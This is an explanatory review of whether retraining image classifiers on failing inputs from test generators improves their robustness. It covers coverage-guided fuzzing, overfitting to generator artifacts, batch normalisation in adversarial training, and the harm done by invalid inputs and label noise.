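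If coverage helps find failures that are more useful for retraining, the first version should produce more robust networks. Yang and colleagues compared the two on 11 measures and found no significant difference on any. The p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance alone, ranged from 0.079 to 0.487, against the usual cut-off of 0.05. The test could have missed a small advantage, so this does not prove that the two kinds of failure are equally useful. But coverage-guided tools use much of their computing time to track coverage, and a benefit too small to detect would hardly justify that time.

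The replication also confirmed two patterns from the earlier study. Clean accuracy was lower after retraining (p = 0.002), and networks trained against gradient-based attacks such as PGD did worse on DeepHunter's images than the original networks did (p = 0.024).

Yan and colleagues attributed the second pattern to differences in how the images were altered, since PGD changes individual pixels and cannot rotate or blur an image. To check this, Yang and colleagues split DeepHunter into two halves, one that could change only contrast, brightness, noise and individual pixels, and one that could only move, scale, shear, rotate or blur the image. Adversarial training protected no better against the first half than against the second. This result counts against the explanation but does not rule it out, because brightening a whole image can shift its pixels further than PGD's limit allows.

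Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, made a similar comparison on a more practical task, finding people in photographs of crowds. They scored the network by mean average precision, which is high when the network finds the people without marking anything else. An altered image counted as a failure if its score was at most 60% of the original's, or at most 30% under a stricter setting. For some networks, the team also required the altered image to raise coverage.

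They set aside a third of the training images as seeds and trained the first network on the rest. They then retrained it on failures made either by natural alterations, such as changes in brightness and cropping, or by an attack. The table gives the average improvement in the score over the first network.

| Test images | Natural alterations, coverage required | Natural alterations, not required | Attack images, coverage required | Attack images, not required |
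|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 26.29% | 25.93% | 26.35% | 27.16% |
| Corrupted | 36.71% | 39.34% | 35.93% | 36.38% |
| Adversarial | 60.25% | 63.46% | 63.50% | 67.19% |

Requiring extra coverage brought no clear benefit, and in five of the six comparisons the networks without the requirement did slightly better. That small lead is weak evidence because each average without the requirement comes from only two networks. The two that averaged 63.46% scored 58.34% and 68.58%.

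The improvements are large, even on clean images, where the first network scored 43.45% and the retrained ones about 55%. Some of this probably came from extra data. The first network was not trained on the images set aside as seeds, while the retrained networks were trained on altered versions of them and, according to the paper's description, on the originals too. Networks retrained with and without the coverage requirement both had this advantage, so it does not affect the comparison between them.

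### Choosing failures by loss or confidence

Defenders of retraining can reply that these studies discredit coverage, and that generators that choose failures by another measure do better. RobOT, the test-and-retrain procedure of Wang and colleagues, scores failures by first-order loss, which estimates how much further an attack could raise the loss within the permitted alterations. A value near zero means that the loss is roughly at a local peak, so the image is about as bad for the network as any similar image. One of RobOT's selection rules, KM-ST, ranks the failures by this value and draws from every part of the ranking, so the retraining set includes both extreme and milder cases.

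CLOVER, the generator in the later paper by Wang and colleagues, looks at what surrounds a failure. It makes several slightly altered copies of the failing input and averages the network's confidence in the same wrong answer:

$$CC(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_c(t_i)$$

Here *t* is the failing input, *c* is the wrong label that the network gives it, and *f<sub>c</sub>*(*t<sub>i</sub>*) is the network's confidence in that label for the *i*-th of the *n* copies. The team calls the result contextual confidence. In the paper's example, the confidences for three copies are 0.90, 0.11 and 0.70, so the score is 1.71/3 = 0.57. A second failure from the same seed scores 0.82, so CLOVER ranks it higher, although the network's output for the two failures themselves is identical. The low 0.11 suggests that the first failure lies near the edge of the region where the network makes this mistake, whereas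 the second seems to lie further inside it. Correcting the second should therefore correct more of its neighbours.

The score also guides the search for new failures. Suppose CLOVER is working on a handwritten 9 that it has already altered so that the network answers "4":

1. It finds other 9s whose highest-scoring failures also made the network answer "4".
2. It subtracts each of those 9s from its failing version, which leaves only the alteration.
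3. It adds one of these alterations to the current failure, then adjusts the result along the gradient, the direction in which small pixel changes most affect the network's output.
4. It keeps the new version if its score is higher, and tries the next alteration.

For retraining, CLOVER spreads its choices as evenly as possible across the seeds and favours high scores.

Wang and colleagues compared the generators by retraining the same networks and measuring robust accuracy on a separate validation set. CLOVER's gain was 48–100% larger than RobOT's and 67–129% larger than that of ADAPT, a coverage-guided generator. These percentages compare the sizes of the gains, so if RobOT had raised robust accuracy by 10 points, CLOVER would have raised it by about 15 to 20.

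Most of this lead seems to come from how CLOVER generates failures rather than how it chooses among them. When the team applied different selection rules to the same pool of failures, contextual confidence beat random selection by only 11–18%. It beat KM-ST, RobOT's rule, by 12–18%, so KM-ST did about as well as random selection. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and cite an earlier experiment in which random selection also came close to KM-ST. CLOVER also outperformed RobOT when it used RobOT's loss measure instead of contextual confidence.

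"Random" here means chosen at random from a pool of adversarial images that a search had already found. The result shows that elaborate rules for choosing among failures may add little once a developer has a good supply of them. Randomly altered images might not have worked as well.

The reply is therefore partly right. A better search can find failures that are more useful for retraining than those a coverage-guided search finds. But CLOVER's retraining gains were measured on networks that had ordinary training. For adversarially trained networks, the team compared how many failures the generators found and how varied they were, but did not test whether retraining on those failures made the networks more robust. The results therefore don't show whether CLOVER would help a developer who already uses adversarial training.

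Contextual confidence could also be a poor guide for a generator that makes larger changes. If an altered 9 has become a 4, the network will probably classify its neighbours as 4s with high confidence too, so the input will get a high score even though its label, 9, is now wrong.

### A large gain reported in 2026

Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, tested seven coverage measures with three ways of choosing which seed to alter next on four image datasets, 84 set-ups in all. Their generator applied changes such as fog, rain, blur and brightness. They retrained each network on failures found with one coverage measure and tested it on failures found with the others.

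| Images | Original network, clean images | Original network, held-out failures | Retrained network, held-out failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.98% | 2.66% | 89.44% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 92.83% | 7.12% | 68.63% |
| Traffic signs | 99.69% | 1.13% | 77.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.00% | 0.39% | 85.44% |

Accuracy on the held-out failures rose by about 77 points on average, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.37 points. But the CIFAR-100 result looks too good. The retrained network was more accurate on altered images chosen because they had caused errors than the original network was on ordinary photographs.

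The choice of seeds is a likely explanation. Vekariya and colleagues used every test image that the original network labelled correctly. On CIFAR-100 this gave 7,400 seeds and 923,289 failing inputs, or about 125 per seed. The searches with different coverage measures all started from the same seeds, so the retraining data probably included other altered versions of most of the pictures in the robustness test. Retraining also used altered copies of many of the original test images, although the paper treats those images as an independent check on clean accuracy because the originals were not used. This is the leakage that Ghamizi and colleagues warned about, and it could inflate both the robustness and clean accuracy results.

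The coverage measure made little difference to the gains, but the choice of seeds mattered a great deal. A rule that kept returning to recently altered images used only 7% of the available seeds on average. Retraining on the failures it found lowered clean accuracy by an average of 21 points, and by nearly 43 points on CIFAR-100. The team's own rule, which limits how often the generator can return to any one seed, used about 78% of the seeds and left clean accuracy almost unchanged after retraining. Variety in the seeds probably helps, since a network retrained on many versions of a few pictures can overfit to them. But in this experiment, using more seeds also meant putting altered copies of more test images into the training data, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

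Because the coverage measures gave similar results, Vekariya and colleagues recommend the fastest ones. On CIFAR-100, the fastest search took 126 minutes and the slowest about six and a half days. They did not test a search without coverage guidance, which would have been faster still. Applying the same fog, blur and brightness changes at random might have produced equally useful training images. Gao and colleagues found that random alterations matched generate-and-retrain on several of the image sets they tested.

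## Do the gains carry over to failures the generator does not produce?

Vekariya and colleagues retrained and tested their networks with the same kinds of fog, blur and brightness change. A gain on such a test may mean that a network has become better at recognising difficult images in general, or only those altered by one program. In use, most difficult images will come from other sources.

### How a network overfits to a generator

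Every generator leaves regular traces in its output. A program that rotates an image estimates new pixel values from neighbouring ones, which blurs the picture slightly. An attack such as FGSM adds a fine pattern of noise. A variational autoencoder smooths away some details, and a text generator that swaps words from a fixed list repeats the same few substitutions. A network can easily learn these traces, though people may not notice them.

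Research on detecting generated images shows how specific the traces are to each generator. According to *CO-SPY* (2025), a network trained to recognise images from one generator, ProGAN, can detect new ProGAN images perfectly and still miss those from another, BigGAN. *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* (2026) reports that a large pretrained network, fine-tuned on images from one version of Stable Diffusion, relied on peculiarities that other generators' images lack. Unlike these detectors, a retrained classifier is not trained to find traces, but its loss function does not stop it from using them.

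Suppose a developer retrains a digit classifier on failing inputs from an autoencoder, and most of these are 9s with slightly soft edges. The network can lower its loss by learning more about the shapes a 9 can take, or by learning that soft edges usually go with the label 9. Either would raise accuracy on new images from the same autoencoder, but only learning the shapes would help with untidy handwriting. The soft-edge rule would cause new errors on blurred 4s.

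A trace can also do harm when it is not tied to a particular label. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) compressed and rebuilt 100,000 real photographs with the autoencoders of three image generators. Networks trained on the rebuilt photographs were 69.7% to 70.6% accurate on real ones, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on the originals. Accuracy fell much further, from 51.6% to about 37%, when the researchers filtered the images to leave only fine detail, but by less than two points when they left only coarse structure. The rebuilt photographs kept their subjects and labels, so the damage probably came from changes in fine texture.

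### Training on one distortion and testing on another

The classic demonstration of this kind of overfitting is *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018). The researchers grouped photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 16 everyday classes such as dog, car and chair, so random guessing would score 6.25%. They trained a separate network from scratch on each of several distortions, including blur, low contrast, rotation and noise, and tested every network on all of them.

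Each specialist network beat human observers by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on. On other distortions, that training helped slightly in a few cases and hurt in others. The clearest failure involved salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other.

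Adding more distortions to the training data did not make networks robust to noise left out of training. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on everything except uniform noise and another on everything except salt-and-pepper noise. Each did well on the eight distortions it was trained on but scored only about 11–14% on the noise left out. A network trained specifically on that noise scored above 70%. Distorting a photograph of a dog does not change its label, so wrong labels cannot explain these results.

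Robustness tests usually exclude the test distortions from training. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that excluding them is not enough. They trained networks on pictures made by overlaying several altered copies of a photograph, then tested them on motion blur, which none of the networks had trained on. Shifted or rotated copies helped considerably, but colour changes did not help at all. Overlaid copies of a shifted photograph look like motion blur, so training on them was in effect training on the test distortion.

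To measure such similarity, the team used the response *g*(*x*) of a trained network's last hidden layer to an image *x*. The effect of an alteration *t* is the average change it causes in that response:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[g(t(x))-g(x)\big]$$

The distance from a set of training alterations *A* to a test corruption is then the distance to the closest member of *A*:

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert f(a)-\bar f(c)\big\rVert$$

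Here $\bar f(c)$ is the average effect of the corruption's random variants. The formula uses the closest alteration rather than the average one because a few similar training examples are often enough to keep error low. In a test with mixed training data, error on one kind of noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had that noise.

Mintun and colleagues trained networks with 512 combinations of nine simple alterations and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, a standard set of 15 corruptions such as noise, blur and simulated weather. Networks tended to make fewer errors on a corruption when their training alterations were closer to it. The rank correlation between this distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

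The team then built a new test for ImageNet networks. They created 30 new corruptions and chose the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, the ImageNet version of the standard set. They made the new test as difficult overall as ImageNet-C for an ordinary network. The table gives the reduction in error, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training.

| Training method | What it does to images | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on the new corruptions |
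|---|---|---|---|
| Patch Gaussian | Adds random noise in square patches | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AutoAugment | Applies a learned mixture of common changes | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | Blends several simple changes | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | Adds noise learned to be as harmful as possible | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | Also distorts images inside another network | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method helped less on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian lost seven-eighths of its benefit, while AugMix, which makes more varied changes, kept more than half. ANT kept about two-fifths. It is the closest of these to a test generator because it searches for noise that the network handles badly. The last two rows come from published models with different training settings, so small differences between methods mean little. Networks that did not rely mainly on altered images showed no consistent decline, which suggests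 that the new test was not simply harder.

### From artificial changes to natural ones

A network that is robust to one artificial distortion may not be robust to another, but it could still do better on difficult photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, using 204 existing ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. One of their main tests was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that some of the same researchers had collected earlier by following the original ImageNet procedure. Models did worse on these photographs than on the original ones, although people found the two sets about equally easy.

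Better models usually do better on every test, so the team separated robustness from general accuracy. Among 78 models trained without any robustness method, accuracy on the original test predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model exceeds that prediction:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here acc₁ is model *f*'s accuracy on the original test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new one, and β gives the accuracy expected of an ordinary model on the new one. If ordinary models that score 76% on the original test score 64% on the new one, a model that scores 76% and 65% has an effective robustness of one percentage point.

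Effective robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and for adversarial attacks the correlation was −0.05. Only training on much larger and more varied collections of photographs helped on several natural tests, and it helped unevenly. The best model trained this way reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

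There were exceptions. Adversarially trained models were unusually consistent across neighbouring video frames, which differ slightly from each other, much as attacked images differ from their originals. On one video test, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but their overall accuracy was so much lower that the ResNet-50 versions still scored 8.5 points below the ordinary model on the hardest frames. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, one adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than the same model without adversarial training.

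Mintun and colleagues suggest that similarity may explain why studies of natural images have found conflicting results. If so, training on artificial changes should help with natural ones that look similar and do little for others. They did not test this on natural images, but the video result fits it well.

### Current vision models

Most of the networks in these studies were trained only on ImageNet photographs. Larger vision models now train on billions of web images, and Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that those images already include blur, noise and compression damage. A high score on ImageNet-C therefore no longer shows that these models can handle kinds of damage they did not see in training.

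The team, which includes Geirhos, designed six distortions that are very rare on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. They compared 58 vision models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 19 people tested in a laboratory. The best models matched the best human observer on three distortions and did far better on the other three. The severe failures of 2018 therefore don't predict well how the best models handle unfamiliar images.

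A large model can still improve a great deal when trained on the exact test distortions. Li and colleagues fine-tuned one on more than 336,000 training images with the six distortions, mainly to check that the distorted images still contained enough information to be classified.

| Test images | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
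| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Undistorted | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Li and colleagues warn that the model probably learned cues specific to the distortions, so figures like these should not be read as a successful repair, even though they would look like one in a study of test generators. They did not fine-tune on five distortions and test on the sixth, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain a current model would carry over to a distortion it was not trained on.

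Better image generators have not removed the problem of traces. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also trained networks entirely on images from 13 text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. When the prompt gave only the class name, newer models made worse training data for recognising real photographs, although their pictures looked better and followed the prompts more closely. They tended to produce a narrow range of attractive pictures. Detailed captions improved variety and structure but did little for texture.

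Newer image generators also made worse training data for object detection, the task of locating things in a picture. Average precision (higher is better) was 20.2 for detectors trained on real images, 11.9 with images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), and 3.1 with images from Qwen-Image (2025). *Fast and Useful* (2026) reports a similarly large gap for a newer generator, FLUX.2-klein. A classifier trained only on its images scored 15.4% on ImageNetV2 and 6.8% on ImageNet-R, compared with 66.1% and 30.8% for one trained on real photographs.

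Retraining normally mixes generated images with real ones, which should limit the damage, and some mixtures help. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) repainted generated images in the textures of other pictures. The repainted images scored worse on a standard measure of quality, but the classifier trained with them reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the best result reported at the time, so variety of texture may matter more here than realism.

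*CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on generated images raised its accuracy by more than 10% on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and similar renditions that no generator made. The training images came from a diffusion model that gradually changes an object's style or setting, and a filter removed those that no longer showed the right class. The changes of style were good preparation for ImageNet-R, but the same images might help less with an object photographed from an unusual angle.

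### Two kinds of image in one network

Retraining can also lower clean accuracy when every added label is right. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, traced part of this cost to batch normalisation, a step inside many image networks. Networks usually train on small batches of images. For each internal signal *z*, batch normalisation subtracts the batch average μ, divides by the spread σ, and applies a learned scale *a* and shift *b*:

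$$\hat z=a\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+b$$

This keeps signals in a steady range as long as the images in a batch are similar. Suppose a signal averages 2 on clean images and 6 on attacked ones. In an equal mixture, the average is 4, which fits neither group. Signals from clean images then come out too low and those from attacked images too high, and the later layers have to process both.

The method that Xie and colleagues propose, AdvProp, gives the two kinds of image separate normalisation. Each training step works as follows:

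1. The program takes a batch of clean images and attacks the current network to make an altered copy of each one.
2. The clean images pass through the network with the main normalisation layers.
3. The altered copies pass through the same network with a second, auxiliary set of normalisation layers.
4. The program adds the two losses and updates the weights, which both kinds of image share apart from the normalisation layers.

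After training, developers discard the auxiliary layers and use only the main ones. The next table gives clean ImageNet accuracy for four sizes of ResNet, with changes in percentage points.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | −3.2 | +0.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3% | −1.8 | +0.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | −2.0 | +0.8 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | −1.4 | +0.8 |

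The attacks changed each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels out of 255, so the inherited labels were as reliable as the originals. Adversarial training still lowered accuracy on clean images, but training on similar attacked images raised it slightly when clean and attacked images were normalised separately. Some of the accuracy lost in retraining may therefore come from combining the two kinds of image, and removing wrong labels would not recover it.

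AdvProp also improved accuracy on difficult natural photographs. ImageNet-A contains unmodified pictures chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. AdvProp raised the accuracy of a large network, EfficientNet-B7, on these pictures from 37.7% to 44.7%, while adversarial training without separate layers raised it to 40.4%. A smaller network, EfficientNet-B3, gained only 0.1 points from AdvProp, so the method seems to need a network with enough capacity to learn from both clean and adversarial images.

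Researchers disagree about why separate layers work. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) reports that clean and attacked images produce significantly different averages and spreads, which supports Xie and colleagues' explanation. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, 2024) finds that the difference between the two kinds of image is not very large, and that separate learned scales and shifts matter more than separate averages. Under both explanations, the network does better when some of its parameters can differ between clean and altered images.

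None of these experiments used failing inputs from a test generator. Such inputs often differ from the training data more than attacked images do, so mixing them with that data could do more harm. They may also have wrong labels, which separate normalisation would not correct. The explanation based on batch averages does not apply to networks that normalise each image separately, as most vision transformers do.

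### Retraining on failures that people found

The best evidence that failures can be useful beyond the set they came from comes from photographs rather than generated images. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes AdaVision, a tool that helps people search billions of web photographs for groups of pictures that a model gets wrong. A user types a topic such as "stop sign", marks the model's answers on some of the retrieved pictures as right or wrong, and can reject pictures that are off topic. The tool then searches for pictures similar to the failures, and a language model, GPT-3, suggests further topics.

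The team used this process to find, for example, that a large ImageNet classifier tended to answer "microwave" when shown a kitchen worktop and "cauldron" when shown a witch's hat. They fine-tuned that classifier on 600 images, 20 from each of 30 topics, covering six classes, including banana, broom and candle. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on 600 ordinary web photographs of the same classes.

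| Test images | Before | After 600 ordinary photographs | After 600 AdaVision photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New web photographs on the 30 topics | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| Google Images photographs on the 30 topics | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| Related topics with other labels | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| All of ImageNet | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |
| The six classes in five other collections | 78.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |

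The gain held on photographs from Google Images, so it did not depend on the collection that supplied the training images. The team also tested the model on related topics to check for overcorrection. After training the model on witches with brooms, for example, they tested it on witches with cauldrons. Accuracy on such topics did not fall. The team also used five other collections, including ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2.

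In the control, ordinary pictures of the same classes accounted for 9.9 of the 18.6 points gained on new photographs of the 30 topics, and for 4.1 of the 6 points gained in the five other collections. The search for failures therefore added 8.7 points on the problems people had identified, but only about 2 points beyond them. The experiment covered six classes and one round of testing on a very capable model. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues caution that smaller models may forget more of what they had learned.

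### What separates the successes from the failures

Similarity between the added training images and the test images explains much of where the gains carried over. Training on images with patches of noise helped networks handle other noise, training on images with altered styles was associated with better results on paintings and sculptures, and training on photographs of brooms in odd settings helped with other photographs of brooms. Developers who can describe the difficult conditions a model will face are more likely to add useful training data than those who collect whatever failures a generator finds.

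Varied alterations help when those conditions are unknown, because a wider range is more likely to include something close to a new difficulty. But it is hard to get variety from an image generator without losing control of the content. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) reports that strong edits by generators not tuned to the task often produced distorted pictures or the wrong kind of object, for example when the classes were closely related. Weak edits avoided this but added little new information.

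The inputs added in the AdaVision experiment also shared no artifacts that distinguished them from ordinary photographs, and people had checked them. Generated failures usually do share such artifacts, and usually nobody has checked them. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) found that giving the generator a real training image as well as the class name reduced both content errors and the generator's characteristic style. Most test generators already start from a real seed, but the search then moves away from it.

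Model size and earlier training also matter. The clearest gains on difficult photographs came from EfficientNet-B7 and the large classifier in the AdaVision study, both of which were already accurate. These studies differ in too many ways to show which condition matters most.

Developers can test whether a network has overfitted to a trace the generator leaves in its images. If the generator uses an autoencoder, they can pass ordinary training images through it without searching for failures, then retrain a control network on the rebuilt images. If the control network gains as much on the generator's new failures as the network retrained on failing inputs, the gain probably came from getting used to the autoencoder. Developers can also rebuild the ordinary test images. If a retrained network does better on the rebuilt images but no better on the originals, it has learned to handle the generator's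 output and has learned little from the failures about the objects in the pictures.

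## How can invalid inputs damage a model during training?

Suppose a generator starts from a handwritten 1 and lengthens the stroke at the top until the picture shows a 7. The classifier correctly classifies it as a 7. But the picture still has the label "1" from the original image, so the generator records a failure, and retraining adjusts the weights towards classifying the picture as a 1. With enough pictures like this, the network learns to misclassify some 7s as 1s.

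Generators that build digits with an image-generating network often produce digits that don't match their labels. Riccio and Tonella found that, among the failing MNIST inputs that people could read, only 58% of those from Sinvad and 54% of those from a similar tool, Feature Perturbations, still showed the digit named by the label. The figure was 99% for DLFuzz, which makes slight changes to pixels.

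### Why failures include so many invalid inputs

Keeping only the failures raises the share of invalid inputs. Suppose, for illustration, that a generator makes 1,000 inputs, of which 10% are invalid, and that the network's answer differs from the inherited label on 80% of the invalid inputs and 5% of the valid ones. The failures then consist of 80 invalid inputs and 45 valid ones, so the invalid share rises from 10% to 64%.

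| Inputs | Generated | Share that fail | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Valid | 900 | 5% | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 12.5% | 125 |

Only 10% of the generated inputs were invalid, but 80 of the 125 failures are, or 64%.

Invalid inputs fail more often because a valid input fails only when the network misclassifies it, while a 1 that has been changed into a 7 keeps the label 1 and fails whenever the network correctly classifies it as a 7. An unrecognisable picture has no correct label, and a random guess among ten digits would match the inherited label only one time in ten.

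If *v* is the invalid share of everything generated, *a* the failure rate of invalid inputs and *b* the failure rate of valid ones, the contamination of the failures is

$$c=\frac{va}{va+(1-v)b}$$

Contamination, *c*, rises as the network improves. If *b* falls from 5% to 1%, only nine valid inputs fail, and contamination rises to 80 out of 89, or 90%. A weak network that gets 20% of the valid inputs wrong produces 180 valid failures, and contamination is 31%. Developers who repeatedly generate inputs and retrain may therefore collect worse data each time the network improves.

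Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) partly measured this effect in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with AutoAttack, and their network, the most robust on that benchmark at the time, got 2,629 wrong. Three people and GPT-4 then classified those images, and the team judged 727 (28%) invalid. Nobody checked the images the network got right. If all of those were valid, 7% of the full set was invalid, and selecting failures raised the invalid share nearly fourfold, but the real increase may be smaller.

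### How the added labels change the answer

Whether these inputs change what the network learns depends on how many genuine examples resemble them. Suppose there are *n* genuine examples and *m* added ones, and let the densities *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) measure how common inputs like *x* are in each group. In a small region around *x*, the ratio of genuine to added examples is then *n p*(*x*) to *m q*(*x*).

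Write *P*(*y*|*x*) for the share of the genuine examples there that have label *y*, and *Q*(*y*|*x*) for the same share of the added ones. The total weight of label *y* in the region is

$$w_y=n\,p(x)\,P(y|x)+m\,q(x)\,Q(y|x)$$

The usual loss for a classifier, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the network's confidence in the given label. If the network's confidence in label *y* is *f<sub>y</sub>*, the region adds −Σ *w<sub>y</sub>* log *f<sub>y</sub>* to the total loss. The confidences must sum to 1. Under that constraint, the loss is lowest when the ratio *w<sub>y</sub>*/*f<sub>y</sub>* is the same for every label, so each confidence is proportional to its label's weight:

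$$f_y^{*}(x)=\frac{n\,p(x)\,P(y|x)+m\,q(x)\,Q(y|x)}{n\,p(x)+m\,q(x)}$$

The ideal output is therefore an average of the two label distributions, weighted by the number of examples of each kind nearby. Suppose a region contains 40 genuine 7s with a short top stroke and 60 added images that look just like them but were made by altering 1s and are still labelled 1. The ideal output there is 40% confidence in 7 and 60% in 1, so the network now classifies such 7s as 1s.

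Those 60 images equal 0.1% of the 60,000 MNIST training images. If 7s of this shape are equally common in the test set, about seven of its 10,000 images have it. Misreading all seven would lower clean accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, which is too little for the usual limits on retraining to catch.

Retraining can repair a network for the same reason. Valid failing inputs often come from regions with few genuine examples, so adding a few correctly labelled ones can change the network's answer there, but wrong labels have just as much influence.

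The formula assumes that the network can fit each region separately, which real networks do only approximately. Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) found in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* that the approximation is often good. They gave 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images a label drawn at random from all ten classes. In a typical neighbourhood, about 73% of the images then had the right label and about 3% had each of the other labels. The trained network's confidences were close to those shares.

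### Why random wrong labels do less harm

Label noise means wrong labels in training data, and neural networks can tolerate a lot of it. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept every correctly labelled example and added others with random labels. A network trained on MNIST with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one reached 91% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with ten randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one, the best network reached 85%.

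The mixture formula accounts for this. Of the 100 random labels, about ten are right by chance, so the right label makes up about 11 of every 101 labels and each wrong label about 10. The right label is still the most common, but the margin is so small that detecting it takes a lot of data. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correctly labelled images when there were ten random labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

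Random noise does little harm because it divides its weight among many wrong answers. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, calculated the point at which an ideal classifier fails. If a share ε of the examples have wrong labels, spread evenly over *s* wrong classes, the right label has weight 1 − ε and each wrong one has ε/*s*. These are equal when

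$$\varepsilon=\frac{s}{s+1}$$

With ten classes, the tipping point is 90% if errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, and 50% if all the errors in a class go to a single wrong label. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that when evenly spread noise is below the tipping point, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the amount of data grows.

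Oyen and colleagues also tested several training methods on CIFAR-10. The table gives clean accuracy for mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. In the last column, images that resembled another class were more likely to receive that class's label.

| Share of wrong labels | One wrong class, images chosen at random | Five wrong classes, images chosen at random | Five wrong classes, look-alikes more often |
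|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90.6% | 90.7% | 89.8% |
| 40% | 77.8% | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| 60% | 12.3% | 76.0% | 60.2% |
| 80% | 5.2% | 28.2% | 25.4% |

With one wrong class, accuracy collapses as the share of wrong labels rises from 40% to 60%, as the theory predicts. With five, the tipping point is 83% wrong labels, but accuracy has already fallen to 28.2% at 80%. The tipping points assume an ideal classifier, so real classifiers can lose most of their accuracy before reaching them.

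Wrong labels from a test generator are unlikely to be evenly spread. If it is easy to turn a 1 into a 7, the generator may do so hundreds of times, and all of those images get the same wrong label. Drory and colleagues compared randomly spread and clustered wrong labels on MNIST. With 20% of the labels changed at random, the network still scored about 100%. When the same share of wrong labels fell on groups of similar images, with a single label for each group, the score dropped to about 80%. The network learned the wrong answer where wrong labels were in the majority, which was roughly a fifth of the data.

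It is less clear whether plausible wrong labels, such as "7" for a slightly bent 1, are worse than absurd ones, but plausibility probably matters less than how concentrated the errors are in one class. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) describes a common test in which each class has one similar-looking wrong label, and attributes the greater difficulty of this noise to the labels' plausibility. But such noise also puts all the errors into one class, which lowers the tipping point to 50% whatever the class looks like. When Rolnick and colleagues kept the noise equally concentrated and changed only which wrong labels were common, easily confused labels did slightly less damage than randomly chosen ones.

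### Wrong labels near and far from a class boundary

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) notes that blurred or ambiguous inputs are more likely to receive wrong labels. Many of these inputs lie near a class boundary, where the correct label changes. Label noise that depends on the input in this way can be more harmful than noise that depends only on the class, according to *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020).

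However, wrong labels sometimes do more harm far from a class boundary than near it. Oyen and colleagues changed labels on artificial data with known boundaries, and the most damaging noise fell on the examples farthest from them. This noise lowered accuracy noticeably even when only 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. Even an ideal classifier makes some mistakes near a boundary, so moving the boundary slightly has little effect on accuracy, but a false boundary in the middle of a class turns many confident, correct answers into wrong ones. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) makes a similar point about networks of linked items, where wrong labels may do limited harm if they fall on items the model is already unsure about.

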